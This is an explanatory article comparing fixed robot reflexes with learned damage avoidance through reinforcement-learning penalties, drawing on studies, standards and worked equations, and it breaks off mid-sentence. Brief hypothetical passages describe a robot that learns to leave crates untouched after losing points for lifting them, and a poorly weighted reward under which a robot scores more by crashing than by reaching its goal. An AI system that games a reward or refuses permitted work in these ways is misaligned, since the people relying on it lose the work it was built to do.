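# Fixed Protective Reflexes and Learned Damage Avoidance in Robots

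## Two ways to protect a robot from damage

A robot can damage itself during ordinary work, and engineers have two broad ways to prevent this. The first is a fixed reflex, a protective response with a set trigger and a set action. The simplest example is a switch that cuts power to a motor above a certain temperature. The second is learned avoidance, which comes from training the robot's control program and subtracting points whenever damage, or a sign of it, occurs. Many robots use both.

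A robot arm that lifts crates from a table to a shelf can overheat its shoulder motor, because holding a heavy crate in the air takes a steady torque (turning force), and the heat in the motor grows with the square of the torque. The arm can also strike the edge of the table and jar its gears. Overheating is a practical concern for working robots. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, describes motor heat as a critical bottleneck for sustained high performance and says that prolonged overheating may damage the hardware.

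Suppose the arm has fixed reflexes. A sensor measures the shoulder motor's temperature, and at 80 °C, the trip threshold, a cutoff removes the power and a brake locks the joint. At 79 °C the arm still lifts at full speed. The arm also has pressure-sensitive skin to protect it if it hits the table. When the pressure jumps, the arm stops and pulls back by a preset amount. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a similar touch reflex built on a UR10e, a six-joint industrial arm, covered with ten pressure pads. In the simplest version, a pressure rise of more than 6 hectopascals (about the pressure exerted by 6 cm of water) in any pad turns the base by 20 degrees, the shoulder by 35, the elbow by 73 and the first wrist joint by 36.5, regardless of where the contact was. The arm then returns to its earlier pose and resumes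 its task.

An arm with learned avoidance has no such number. Its controller was trained on many thousands of simulated lifts, in which it lost points for heat and knocks. This training can change how the arm moves long before the motor is hot. The arm may carry heavy crates closer to its base, where they need less torque, and swing wide of the table edge.

In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested learned damage avoidance on a walking replica of the animated snowman, which has a heavy head on a slim neck inside a costume that traps heat. They trained one controller with a penalty for neck temperature and one without, then had the robot look upward and turn its head slowly from side to side. Without the penalty, the neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the run to protect it. With the penalty, the controller used less torque well before the 80 °C limit,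 which slightly reduced accuracy. Near the limit it brought the head closer to level, which takes extra torque at first and less afterwards. It learned to do this in training, without a rule for levelling the head. At the end of an hour of the same motion, the motor averaged 77.3 °C. The test covered one motion on one robot, although the team also reports that the motors did not overheat in longer deployments.

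### How a penalty becomes behaviour

Controllers like Olaf's come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The trained function is the policy. It turns what the robot senses (the state, s) into what the robot does (the action, a), fifty times a second in Olaf's case:

a = π(s)

The score for each step is the reward, r. A reward penalty is a negative number that enters the reward when damage, or a sign of it, occurs:

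r = task reward − λc

Here c measures the harm, for instance a knock against the table, and λ is a weight that the designers choose. With this formula, enough reward can outweigh the harm. If a delivered crate earns one point and a knock subtracts half a point, a policy that knocks the table on every delivery still outscores one that leaves the crates where they are. Designers who don't want to trade damage against reward can track harm separately and cap its expected total. Mahajan and Seymour (2026) review this approach, among several others, in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*. However, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a limit on expected harm cannot guarantee that any individual action is safe.

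Training aims at the return, G, which is the sum of future rewards. Each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Discounting matters a good deal for heat. Fifty decisions a second for 40 seconds make 2,000 steps, and with γ at 0.99, a common setting, a penalty 2,000 steps away counts for about two billionths of its face value. A penalty that arrived only when the motor burned out would hardly affect what the policy does while the motor is cool. Müller and colleagues get round this by penalising the rise in temperature as it happens. Their penalty stays at zero as long as

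dT/dt ≤ k(80 − T)

where T is the motor's temperature in °C and k is a constant. A cool motor may heat up quickly, a motor at 79 °C only very slowly, and a motor at 80 °C not at all. The points therefore go missing at about the same moment as the torque that caused the heating.

The value function is a learned estimate of the return that will follow from a given state and action:

Q(s, a) = expected G after action a in state s

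Picking up another heavy crate should have a lower value when the shoulder is at 75 °C than when it is at 40 °C, even if no damage would follow for a while. Training with estimates like this can teach the robot to avoid the earlier choices that lead to damage.

One more component often sits between the policy and the motors. A safety filter checks each command and replaces the unsafe ones:

φ(s, a) = a′

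*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines the ideal filter as one that intervenes only when the proposed action would take the robot into a state from which it can no longer stay safe. On the lifting arm, such a filter would pass an ordinary swing unchanged (a′ = a) and alter one that would carry a crate into the table. A touch reflex acts only after a sensor reading, whereas a filter acts on the command before it reaches the motors. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides the filter into a monitor that scores the risk, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and a mechanism that intervenes. Engineers can write these parts by hand or train them, so a filter can be a fixed or a learned protection.

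### The withdrawal reflex, and what animals learn from pain

Much of the vocabulary comes from physiology. When a person touches a hot stove, nerve endings called nociceptors send a signal to the spinal cord. Circuits there excite the muscles that bend the limb and inhibit those that straighten it, so the hand pulls away without needing the cerebral cortex. This is called the nociceptive withdrawal reflex. Nociception means detecting and signalling potentially damaging stimulation. The term does not imply feeling, and Babayeva and colleagues use it in this sense for their robot arm.

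The reflex has something like a trip threshold with a built-in safety margin. According to *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior* (Morrison, Perini and Dunham, 2013), heat nociceptors begin to fire at around 38 to 42 °C, while the proteins in tissue start to break down at about 45 °C. The signal indicates a risk of injury, and the margin causes false alarms.

Animals that get hurt also learn to avoid or escape the pain. In *Rate and Temporal Coding Mechanisms in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Urien, Xiao and colleagues (2018) sounded a tone and, three seconds later, aimed a painfully hot laser at a rat's hind paw. A rat that moved its paw in the interval avoided the heat altogether. Over 50 trials, 13 of 20 rats did this increasingly often, while the other seven showed no such trend. The harmless tone came to trigger much the same movement that the heat would have provoked. *How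 Accurate Appraisal of Behavioral Costs and Benefits Guides Adaptive Pain Coping* describes older experiments in which dogs also had to discover what to do. They learned to jump a barrier to escape electric shocks, and did so faster with each exposure.

In people, the spinal cord pulls the affected body part away within milliseconds, and the brain then plans a movement of the whole body away from the danger. *ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a humanoid robot the same sequence. A fixed touch reflex reaches the robot's motors within 10 milliseconds, and a learned policy keeps the robot balanced and walks it away from the contact over the following seconds.

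The animal withdrawal reflex seems to be inborn but open to some change. Morrison and colleagues describe work on rats and cats in which touch signals from muscle twitches during sleep appear to tune the reflex. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* argues that the spinal cord can even learn from the consequences of a movement, but only within narrow limits, since an experimenter cannot train just any response. The human evidence is mixed. Babayeva and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, write that posture modulates the reflex, while *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change* reports no adaptation to a changed joint position or to brief practice.

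### Designs that mix the two

Urien's rats combined an inborn movement with a learned trigger, and the same distinction applies to robot designs. An early example is a hopping leg from 2014, described in *Can Active Impedance Protect Robots from Landing Impact?*, which Dallali, Kormushev and colleagues wanted to land without breaking its gearbox. In their simulation, a 12.68 kg leg fell from 20 cm, and the landing force could reach 1,600 newtons, about thirteen times the leg's weight. As a protective movement, the leg briefly retracted around the moment of landing.

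The designers fixed the form of this retraction as a single pulse and left three numbers open: when the pulse starts, when it ends and how large it is. Reinforcement learning then searched for the best three numbers over 500 simulated drops, with a reward that fell as the peak torque in the joint rose:

r = e^(−0.001 × peak torque)

If the joint was stiff, the pulse had to begin just before impact, so the robot would need to predict the landing. If the joint was springy, the pulse could begin just after impact, because the spring delayed the shock. The team did all of this tuning in simulation and left testing the reflex on the real leg to future work. They dropped the real leg only to measure how an impact unfolds, and found that a sound recording registered the landing 25 milliseconds before the joint's torque sensor did.

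Is such a retraction fixed or learned? People chose its form, training chose its numbers, and once the search was over the pulse had no means of changing further. It helps to ask separately about what sets a protection off and about what the protection then does:

| | Fixed response | Learned response |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed trigger** | The arm's motor loses power at 80 °C; the skin reflex on the UR10e | The sound of landing starts a leg retraction that training has tuned |
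| **Learned trigger** | A trained estimate of danger starts a preset stop | Olaf's policy eases the torque as the neck motor warms |

The hopping leg fits its cell only roughly, because the simulated search also set the starting time. A real leg could use the sound of landing as its trigger. For the opposite mixture, Mahajan and Seymour describe robots that learn what their sensors should report during a task and treat any departure from those readings as a fault. If the fault simply halts the lifting arm, training has shaped the trigger but not the response.

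### Fixed, fast, and built in hardware

How quickly a protection acts depends on the sensors, the computation and the route to the motors. A fixed reflex can be slow at every one of these, although people often call it "hardwired", which suggests speed. Babayeva and colleagues read their robot's skin about 25 times a second, so up to 40 milliseconds can pass before a touch registers. Olaf's learned policy runs twice as often. The reflex that Wang and colleagues built is faster than either because its sensors report 300 times a second and its commands go straight to the motors, without waiting up to 20 milliseconds for the policy's next update.

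"Fixed" here means that training does not change the reflex, though people may be able to. A fixed reflex can be a physical part, such as a thermal fuse that melts, which no download can alter. It can also be software. The thresholds on the UR10e are numbers in a program, which the team picked by trial, and the robot's own computer calculates Wang and colleagues' reflex afresh at each contact. A cutoff in the arm's firmware, the software stored in its motor controllers, is also fixed in this sense. Training the policy does not change the cutoff's 80 °C threshold, but a technician with the right access could raise it to 95 °C. "Learned" does not mean that learning continues, since Müller and colleagues froze Olaf's policies before putting them on the robot.

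People who would rely on the cutoff and people who would rely on the trained policy disagree on three questions. The first is which protection still works in situations that nobody planned or trained for, such as a new gripper or a heatwave in the warehouse. The second is which one can be overridden, and whether the policy, a competing reward, retraining, or a person with access to the firmware would override it. The third is whether either could turn into a drive that keeps steering the arm where it no longer protects anything. For example, the robot might leave crates on the table because it once lost points for lifting them.

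## The case for fixed reflexes

Safety engineers who favour fixed reflexes argue that these reflexes are fast, can be tested without the policy, and still work if the policy's training went badly. Much of this thinking comes from work on robot arms that share a workspace with people. *Safe Robot Reflexes* (Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, 2025) defines a reflex as a pre-defined reaction to an unforeseen collision. The reflex temporarily adjusts or replaces the robot's normal commands to prevent injury to people and damage to the robot or its surroundings.

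### From a knock to a reaction

An arm without pressure-sensitive skin can still detect that it has hit a table, because its motors then have to push harder than the movement alone requires. The calculation starts from a model of the arm, which gives the torque that each joint needs for a given motion:

τ_model = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q)

Here q stands for the joint angles, q̇ for their speeds and q̈ for their accelerations. The first term is the torque that accelerates the arm's mass. The second covers the forces that moving joints exert on one another, and the third holds the arm up against gravity. Subtracting the torque that the motors actually deliver leaves the external torque, which comes from outside the arm:

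τ_ext = τ_model − τ_motor

Suppose the lifting arm's model predicts a shoulder torque of 60 newton-metres, but the sensor there reads 75. The difference is −15 newton-metres, so something is pushing back against the arm. If the trip threshold is 10 newton-metres in either direction, the robot registers a collision. Acceleration is hard to measure cleanly, so many robots track the arm's momentum instead and look for changes that the motors and gravity didn't cause.

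The reflex then sends its own command to the motors. Vorndamme and colleagues list ten candidate reactions, most of them variations on stopping, retracting and going limp:

| Reaction | What the motors do after contact | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Hold the arm where it was when it detected the contact | A hand between the arm and the table stays trapped |
| Retract | Move the arm 9 cm in the direction of the outside push | The arm may hit something behind it |
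| Go limp | Support the arm's own weight and nothing more | The arm may drift into something or tip an open container |

Engineers call the limp reaction "zero-g", because the arm floats and a person can push it aside. Its formula is very short:

τ_command = g(q)

In normal operation, the command also includes the path the planning software has chosen. During the limp reaction, the formula omits that path. If a trained policy replaced the planner and ordered a full-speed swing into the table, the order would not affect the motors until the reflex ended. This is the basis for the claim that a reflex works with any policy, good or bad.

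The reflex is also fast. In the design by Vorndamme and colleagues, it runs in a control loop that repeats about a thousand times a second, twenty times as often as Olaf's policy runs.

However, even a reflex this fast does little to reduce the force of the initial impact. Vorndamme and colleagues divide a collision into a brief impact and a slower push that follows. The peak force of the impact depends mainly on the arm's speed and its effective mass at the point of contact. A quick reflex can reduce the push, which helps protect people, since most serious injuries come from crushing after the impact. It is less help to a gearbox that the impact itself could break, which is why Dallali and colleagues' stiff-jointed leg had to start retracting before it landed. A badly trained policy can still make the arm hit the table hard, unless another fixed protection limits the arm's speed.

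### Testing the reflex without the policy

Vorndamme and colleagues test reactions on a physical robot to decide which are safe. In their main example, an arm picks up an open container of screws and sets it down elsewhere on a table, with an experienced operator close by. The team first identifies four possible situations for unexpected contact, based on whether the gripper is empty or holding the container and whether the operator's hand is free to move or pinned.

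The team then chooses what to measure and sets the limits. After a contact, the arm may travel at most 10 cm, at no more than 0.25 metres per second, and the container may tilt by no more than 10 degrees. Contact forces must stay below the standard limits for a human hand. Finally, the team stages a worst-case version of the contacts in the laboratory. A reaction that stays within the limits in these tests should also stay within them on the job.

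None of these measurements depends on how a policy was learned. An engineer could retrain the policy and still rely on the results, provided the new version moves no faster and gets into no situation the tests left out. If training shaped the reaction itself, each new round could change what the laboratory had measured.

According to Vorndamme and colleagues, current safety standards rule out machine learning in robot reflexes because it lacks safety guarantees. But they would accept a trained program that chooses among reactions if every one of them has passed the tests for the situation at hand.

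The method's own weak point is that the robot must know what kind of contact it is in. Going limp frees a pinned hand, but stopping may keep it pinned. The team assumes one person and one unexpected contact at a time. They also assume that either the workspace rules out other kinds of contact or software identifies them correctly. They accept that some tasks would need better perception than robots have today. If no tested reaction suits the situation, their arm stops before the collision and waits.

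### What the standards require of a protective stop

Industrial robots already have to pass a version of this test. A new edition of the main international standard, ISO 10218, came out in February 2025, with Part 1 covering the robot and Part 2 the complete installation. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the installation must have a protective stop that ends all the hazardous machine functions the protective device is meant to control. For example, if a person walks through a light barrier around the lifting arm, the arm has to halt.

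The standard also specifies how reliable the stop must be, using a scale from ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. The scale measures how often a safety function fails in a way that leaves people unprotected, and runs from performance level a, the lowest, to level e. The default for a protective stop is level d, which means less than one such failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous operation. The default for an emergency stop is one step lower, level c.

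The previous edition, from 2011, generally required level d and a "category 3" design for safety-related control functions. In a category 3 design, a single fault, such as a relay that sticks, must not disable the stop. Designers usually achieve this with two independent channels. IBF Solutions reports that the new edition largely replaces this blanket rule with a default level for each safety function. Designers who want to depart from a default must carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. Very weak robots usually need only level b. Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers who follow the standard have also been presumed to meet the corresponding safety requirements of EU machinery law.

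Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) has separate clauses on performance, fault detection and how people set the parameters of a safety function. This suits a fixed reflex well, because an engineer can estimate how often a stop will fail from the failure rates of its sensors, relays and brakes. A trained policy can make a dangerous decision while every component is working, so a calculation based on component failures would miss the main problem.

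But this record of reliability mostly concerns people. The Robot Report says the standard is meant to keep personnel safe. Its contact limits come from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, whose thresholds Vorndamme and colleagues trace to research on when people begin to feel pain. The rules limit both force and pressure, and they distinguish between clamping a person's hand and pushing their upper arm aside. An engineer can't use these limits to work out how much force a gearbox can withstand. A knock that would hardly bother a person might break a delicate gripper, and a sturdy robot arm could crush a hand without being damaged.

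Protecting people and protecting the robot can also conflict. If an arm stops against a pinned hand, its gears take no further load, but the hand stays pinned. Going limp frees the hand, but the arm may drop what it was carrying. A level d rating for the protective stop therefore doesn't show that the robot will protect itself equally well. The ISO standard also excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so a humanoid for the home would not have to meet Part 1.

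### What a thermal cutoff permits

A thermal shutdown is a simple example of a reflex that mainly protects the robot. Current heats the motor's windings, and the windings lose heat faster the hotter they are compared with the room:

C dT/dt = I²R − (T − T_ambient)/R_th

T is the motor's temperature and I is its current. C is the heat capacity, the energy that warms the motor by one degree. R is the electrical resistance. R_th is the thermal resistance, the number of degrees above room temperature the motor must be to shed one watt.

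Take a motor with R = 0.5 ohm, R_th = 2 K/W and C = 60 J/K in a room at 25 °C, with a cutoff at 100 °C. For simplicity, hold R constant. A current of 10 amperes produces 10² × 0.5 = 50 watts of heat. To shed 50 watts the motor has to be 100 degrees warmer than the room, so without a cutoff it would approach 125 °C. Starting from room temperature, it follows

T(t) = 125 − 100e^(−t/120)

where t is in seconds and 120 is C × R_th. The motor reaches 100 °C when the exponential has fallen to a quarter, which happens at t = 120 × ln 4, or about 166 seconds. The cutoff then removes the power. At 8 amperes the heat is only 32 watts, the motor levels off at 89 °C, and the cutoff never trips.

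The arm can run continuously at up to about 8.7 amperes without triggering the cutoff, so it could hold a crate at 8 amperes for a whole shift. Above that limit, it works at full strength for a while and then loses power, perhaps in the middle of a lift. If the motor is already at 89 °C when the current rises to 10 amperes, the arm will lose power in about 44 seconds. Olaf's policy, by contrast, reduced the torque long before its limit. A shutdown also needs a safe way to end the movement. The lifting arm has a brake that locks the joint, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall over.

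Holding R constant makes the 8-ampere case look safer than it would be. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree, so if R is 0.5 ohm at room temperature, the same motor at 8 amperes would heat toward about 110 °C and trip the cutoff. An engineer who relied on the simple equation to approve 8 amperes would be wrong, but the cutoff would still protect the motor because it measures the temperature of the windings. With a working sensor and a sensible threshold, it doesn't need a correct prediction of how the motor will heat up.

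### Reflexes inside the skin

In the reflexes above, a controller receives a reading and sends out a command. Engineers can shorten this route by putting the decision into the skin itself. A team led by Yu Xinge at City University of Hong Kong has done so, according to the university's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025). The team's paper, *A neuromorphic robotic electronic skin with active pain and injury perception*, has postdoctoral fellow Gao Yuyu as a joint first author and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2025.

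"Neuromorphic" means that the electronics imitate the way nerves signal, and "pain" here means nociception. TechSpot describes a stretchable polymer containing pressure sensors, connected to a circuit that turns pressure into electrical pulses. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a 2025 doctoral thesis that Yu supervised, reports that the skin has a resolution of 10 millinewtons, about the weight of one gram, and that its signals share a single channel. Goodwood reports that when the force crosses a set threshold, the skin triggers a protective movement, such as pulling the limb away, without waiting for the central computer. According to the university, either intense or persistent pressure can set off the reaction.

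The skin can also detect and locate damage to itself, and its modules come apart easily so that a technician can replace the damaged one. No reflex can respond to contact that its sensor misses, so an undetected tear in the skin could leave part of the arm unprotected.

A pressure sensor also offers little protection against a hot surface that barely touches the arm. *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* describes a robot arm that senses heat with a material that generates a voltage when one side is hotter than the other. A circuit amplifies the voltage, and if it exceeds a threshold, a servo motor makes a predetermined movement.

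A learned response can use the same short route from sensor to motor. University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots* presents an earlier electronic skin that also reacts without first sending signals to a central processor. Its developers describe it as capable of "distributed learning at the hardware level". Local circuits therefore favor a fixed reflex only if the alternative is a learned policy running on a slower, more distant computer.

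### False stops and graded reactions

A common objection to thresholds is that they cause false stops. Suppose the lifting arm picks up a crate that is 2 kg heavier than its model assumes, and holds it 80 cm from the shoulder. The extra weight adds almost 16 newton-metres, which looks just like the 15 newton-metre collision in the earlier example. Raising the threshold to 20 newton-metres would prevent this false stop, but the arm would also miss the real collision. Each false stop can delay the work considerably, because in the scheme of Vorndamme and colleagues, an arm that has braked resumes its task only when a person tells it to.

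Builders of reflexes reply that the reaction can vary with the contact. Vorndamme and colleagues' arm responds to a light contact by slowing down on the same path, or by giving way a little while continuing the task. After a severe or repeated contact, it stops the task, for instance by going limp. It then waits for a signal, such as a touch from the operator or the end of a set time, returns to where the collision happened and continues from there.

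Babayeva and colleagues grade the withdrawal itself. They convert the rise in skin pressure, p, into a gain, G, between 0 (no movement) and 1 (full withdrawal):

- below 6 hectopascals, G = 0
- from 6 to 12, G climbs from 0 to 0.35
- from 12 to 20, G climbs from 0.35 to 1
- above 20, G = 1

Within each range, G follows a gentle S-shaped curve. In one version of their reflex, a joint moves by its maximum angle multiplied by G and by a weight for the place of contact. A touch of 9 hectopascals on the forearm gives G = 0.175. The elbow's weight is 0.8 and its maximum is 146 degrees, so it bends by about 20 degrees. At 20 hectopascals the weight is 1 and the elbow bends by the full 146 degrees, if the arm's pose allows it. The ungraded reflex moves the elbow by 73 degrees in both cases.

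Grading the reflex makes false alarms less disruptive but doesn't reduce how often they happen. A light brush against a box still triggers the reflex, but the arm moves only a short way and then resumes its task. The method requires a sensor that can distinguish a light touch from a hard one. On this robot, the pressure reading also depends on the area of contact, where the touch lands and how fast the arm is moving, so the same touch can produce different gains. Some participants in the team's user study couldn't always see a difference between the robot's reactions to light and firm touches.

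The July 2026 study compared three withdrawal reflexes. The uniform reflex was the same for every touch. The location-dependent reflex used the graded formula above, with weights that imitate human withdrawal. The Cartesian reflex moved the touched pad directly away from its own surface for half a second, faster for a harder press. Fifteen people aged 20 to 51 took part, and 60% of them had no experience with robot arms. The arm traced a figure of eight on its side while each person pressed whichever pad had turned from blue to red. Everyone tried all three reflexes in varied order, with at least ten touches each. Participants rated each reflex on questionnaires and voted for their favourites at the end.

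The uniform reflex, which the team had included as a baseline, did surprisingly well. It scored highest for human-likeness, liveliness and likeability, and its lead over the Cartesian reflex was statistically significant on all three scales. It won the vote for which reflex felt safest by seven votes, and the votes for most natural and most human-like by only one or two. Participants said its movement was easy to learn, and Babayeva and colleagues suspect that this predictability explains the result.

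This gives designers a reason to keep a reflex simple when people work beside the robot, although the evidence is thin. With only fifteen participants, a margin of one or two votes means little, and ratings of perceived safety on the questionnaire hardly differed between the reflexes. All three reflexes were fixed, and the team did not compare them with a learned response. The team also measured only participants' impressions, not how well each reflex protected the arm or the person.

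In some poses, the uniform and location-dependent reflexes can move the touched pad towards the person or object that touched it, which is a clear disadvantage for protection. The Cartesian reflex always moves the pad away. Participants chose it, by a single vote, as the most appropriate reaction to touch, but several found it abrupt, and the team suggests making the movement smoother and longer.

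## The case for avoidance learned from penalties

A torque cutoff acts only when a load is dangerous, but ordinary loads can also ruin a robot. Each time a motor in the lifting arm reverses, its gear teeth knock together and weaken slightly, though no single knock comes close to breaking one. Engineers who favour learned avoidance point out that training can penalise this slow wear. The policy can then balance wear against the value of the job and change the robot's movements long before anything breaks.

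To put a price on wear, the designers first have to measure it. Koryakovskiy (2018), in *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics*, does this for Leo, a two-legged robot at Delft University of Technology. Whenever the torque in a gearbox changes direction, a formula gives N, the number of full stress cycles that the last gear could survive at that torque. The gear has 45 teeth. If they share the load equally, each reversal uses up this fraction of the gear's life:

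1 / (45N)

At a torque the gear could survive 20,000 times, one reversal uses up about a millionth of its life. The gear counts as broken when these fractions add up to one.

That fraction can serve as c in the penalised reward, r = r_task − λc. If a delivered crate earns one point and the designers value a gear at 10,000 crates, the weight λ is 10,000 and the reversal subtracts about 0.01 points. The arm then gains a little by reversing less often or more gently, but far more by delivering crates.

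### How a penalty reaches earlier decisions

A single large penalty shows how training changes what the robot does before any harm occurs. Suppose the arm loses 10 points when a crate hits the table, every other reward is zero, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Q-learning, a common training method, moves its estimate for each state and action towards a target:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and "max" picks the action with the highest estimated value there.

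Suppose the arm is swinging too fast to stop within three steps of the table. In the last state before the collision, every action leads to the penalty, so the state is worth −10. The state before it is worth 0.9 × −10 = −9, and the one before that 0.9 × −9 = −8.1. One step earlier, the arm can still brake in time. Continuing to swing is worth −7.29 there, while braking might lose one point for the delay, so the trained arm brakes.

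A touch reflex would start only after the crate had hit the table, too late to soften the initial impact much, whereas an arm that brakes four steps early avoids the impact.

The estimates take time to form, however. In the simplest version of Q-learning, the first collision changes only the estimate for the last state before impact. The second also changes the estimate for the state before that, and so on. The arm therefore has to hit the table several times before it learns to brake in time.

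### Setting a price or a budget

Designers who use a penalty have to choose λ. If it is too low, a robot can score higher by crashing than by reaching its goal. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 points for every step it takes, earns one point at its goal, and loses one point if it hits a hazard, which also ends the run. If the goal is 30 steps away, reaching it gives a total of 1 − 3 = −2 points, while driving straight into a nearby hazard gives about −1.

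*ROSARL* (2023) describes a way to set the penalty without guessing. The program calculates a penalty for unsafe states from its value estimates and the lowest and highest rewards it has received, and updates the penalty as it learns. In one test, an agent crossing a grid received the current penalty as its reward whenever it stepped into lava.

Designers who cap the total damage instead give training this problem to solve:

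maximise E[Σ r_task] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

E stands for the average over many runs, and d is the damage budget. If the arm's gearbox should last 1,500 shifts, for example, the budget is 1/1,500 of its life per shift. A common way to train under such a limit is to adjust λ after each batch of practice runs:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

C is the average damage in the latest batch and η is a small step size. Suppose the budget is 2 units, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.5. If damage averages 5 units in the first batch, λ rises to 0.8. If it averages 3 units in the second, λ rises to 0.9, and if it averages 1.5 in the third, λ falls to 0.85. When training goes well, λ settles at a value where the damage stays within the budget.

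Designers who fix λ choose how heavily to penalize damage and accept however much damage results. If they set a budget instead, they choose how much damage to allow, and training finds λ. For slow wear the budget is often easier to choose, because an engineer is more likely to know how long a gearbox should last than how many crates a reversal is worth. But because the limit applies to an average, a policy could meet it by doing almost no damage on most shifts and a great deal on a few. The robot can also exceed the budget for much of its training, while λ is still changing.

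### When penalties get in the way of learning

Penalties can make a task harder to learn. In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) trained a simulated arm of the small humanoid robot NAO, with one shoulder joint and one elbow joint, to reach for targets. A damage signal appeared when either joint entered the outer tenth of its range and was strongest at the mechanical limit.

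The team compared four kinds of training. The first rewarded the arm only for reaching the target. The second also subtracted a penalty based on the damage signal. The third kept the original reward but gave the policy the damage signal as an extra sensor reading, and the fourth used both the penalty and the reading.

The penalty slowed learning. Over 20 rounds of training, the arm's accumulated error was 44% higher than with the reward alone, although its final accuracy was about the same. The extra sensor reading gave the lowest average error, 31% below the reward alone. This difference was not statistically significant in Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues' own comparison (p = 0.15), although they present it as an improvement.

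These results are evidence against expecting a penalty alone to make a robot do better. They suggest that the policy also needs information about the danger. For example, a penalty for overheating would teach the lifting arm little if its policy had no temperature reading. The results don't show that penalties fail to protect hardware, because a simulated joint suffers no damage at its limit.

A robot that loses points for every impact may also learn to touch nothing. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the impact penalty as a pain signal and offsets part of it with a curiosity bonus. Five neural networks learn to predict the penalty, and the robot earns the bonus only when a contact produces a penalty that they predicted poorly. The bonus formula favours light contacts, which gives the robot a reason to practise touching things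 gently. A plain bonus for surprise would have made hard impacts acceptable whenever the networks failed to predict them.

### A separate memory for danger

If a robot keeps learning while it works, successful avoidance can lead it to forget how to avoid damage. Many training methods store recent experiences in a replay buffer and sample from it to update the value function. Once the arm stops hitting the table, new experiences gradually push the old collisions out of the buffer. The network then trains almost entirely on safe swings, and its value estimates for states near the table can drift. Eventually the arm may hit the table again, relearn to avoid it, and later forget again.

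Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found this cycle even in very simple simulated tasks. A large penalty did not stop it, because the penalty disappeared from the buffer along with the collision. Their remedy, first proposed in 2016, is called intrinsic fear.

A second neural network, the danger model, estimates F(s), the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps. Whenever a catastrophe happens, the program puts the states just before it into a store of dangerous states and the earlier states from the same run into a store of safe ones. Half of the danger model's training examples always come from the dangerous store. The program never deletes anything from that store, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.

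The value function's target then becomes

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

If the penalty weight λ is 5, moving into a state with a 60% risk of catastrophe incurs a penalty of 3 points. The penalty still applies after the last collision has left the replay buffer.

In two toy tasks, agents with intrinsic fear learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely, while standard agents kept returning to it as long as they kept learning. Lipton and colleagues also tested the agents on Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. The agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than standard agents in Seaquest and Asteroids, and lost fewer lives in Asteroids.

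Lipton and colleagues prove that, with an accurate danger model, the extra caution lowers the average reward by at most λε when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in danger at most a fraction ε of the time. With λ at 5 and ε at 1%, the reduction is at most 0.05 points per step. The designers also have to choose how far ahead the danger model predicts. If it predicts only a step or two ahead, it may detect danger only when the catastrophe is already unavoidable.

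None of these tests involved a physical robot. Someone also has to specify which states count as catastrophes, and the robot has to experience a few before the danger model can learn. A permanent record of danger can keep a robot away from a place after the danger has gone. Forgetting during operation is not a problem for a policy that engineers freeze before use, as Müller and colleagues did with Olaf's.

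### Learning the worst case separately

The "max" in the value function's target causes a different problem. Suppose the arm now moves slowly enough to stop at any moment. Even in the last state before it would hit the table, its best action is to stop, so that state is worth zero. The penalty therefore doesn't lower the value of earlier states, and the arm may learn to pass very close to the table's edge on every delivery. It avoids collisions until a crate slips in the gripper or the arm tries a random action.

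Elfwing and Seymour proposed an algorithm called MaxPain for such cases, in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots* (2017). They start from a difference between robots and animals. A robot typically has one controller that treats punishments as negative rewards, whereas some evidence suggests that the brain has a separate system for punishment. MaxPain learns one value function for rewards, r⁺, and another for punishments, r⁻:

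y⁺ = r⁺ + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′)

y⁻ = r⁻ + γ min Q⁻(s′, a′)

The "min" gives each state the value it would have if the worst available action followed. Even for the slow arm, the states on the way to the table now have punishment values of −10, −9 and −8.1. The policy combines the two estimates, so the arm leaves a wider margin. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* suggests that a separate punishment system could also set a lower bound on losses, and stresses the need for safety early in learning.

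Deep MaxPain extended the method to deep neural networks. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) presented a later version, softDMP. SoftDMP replaced the strict maximum and minimum with softer averages, so a single misjudged action had less influence. It also sorted experiences into separate replay buffers for reward and punishment.

In all these versions, the part that seeks the goal and the part that avoids harm learn largely independently, and the robot combines them when it chooses an action. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two during training. Their goal-seeking policy, π⁺, starts from the probabilities that the harm-avoiding policy assigns to each action and adjusts them according to the expected reward:

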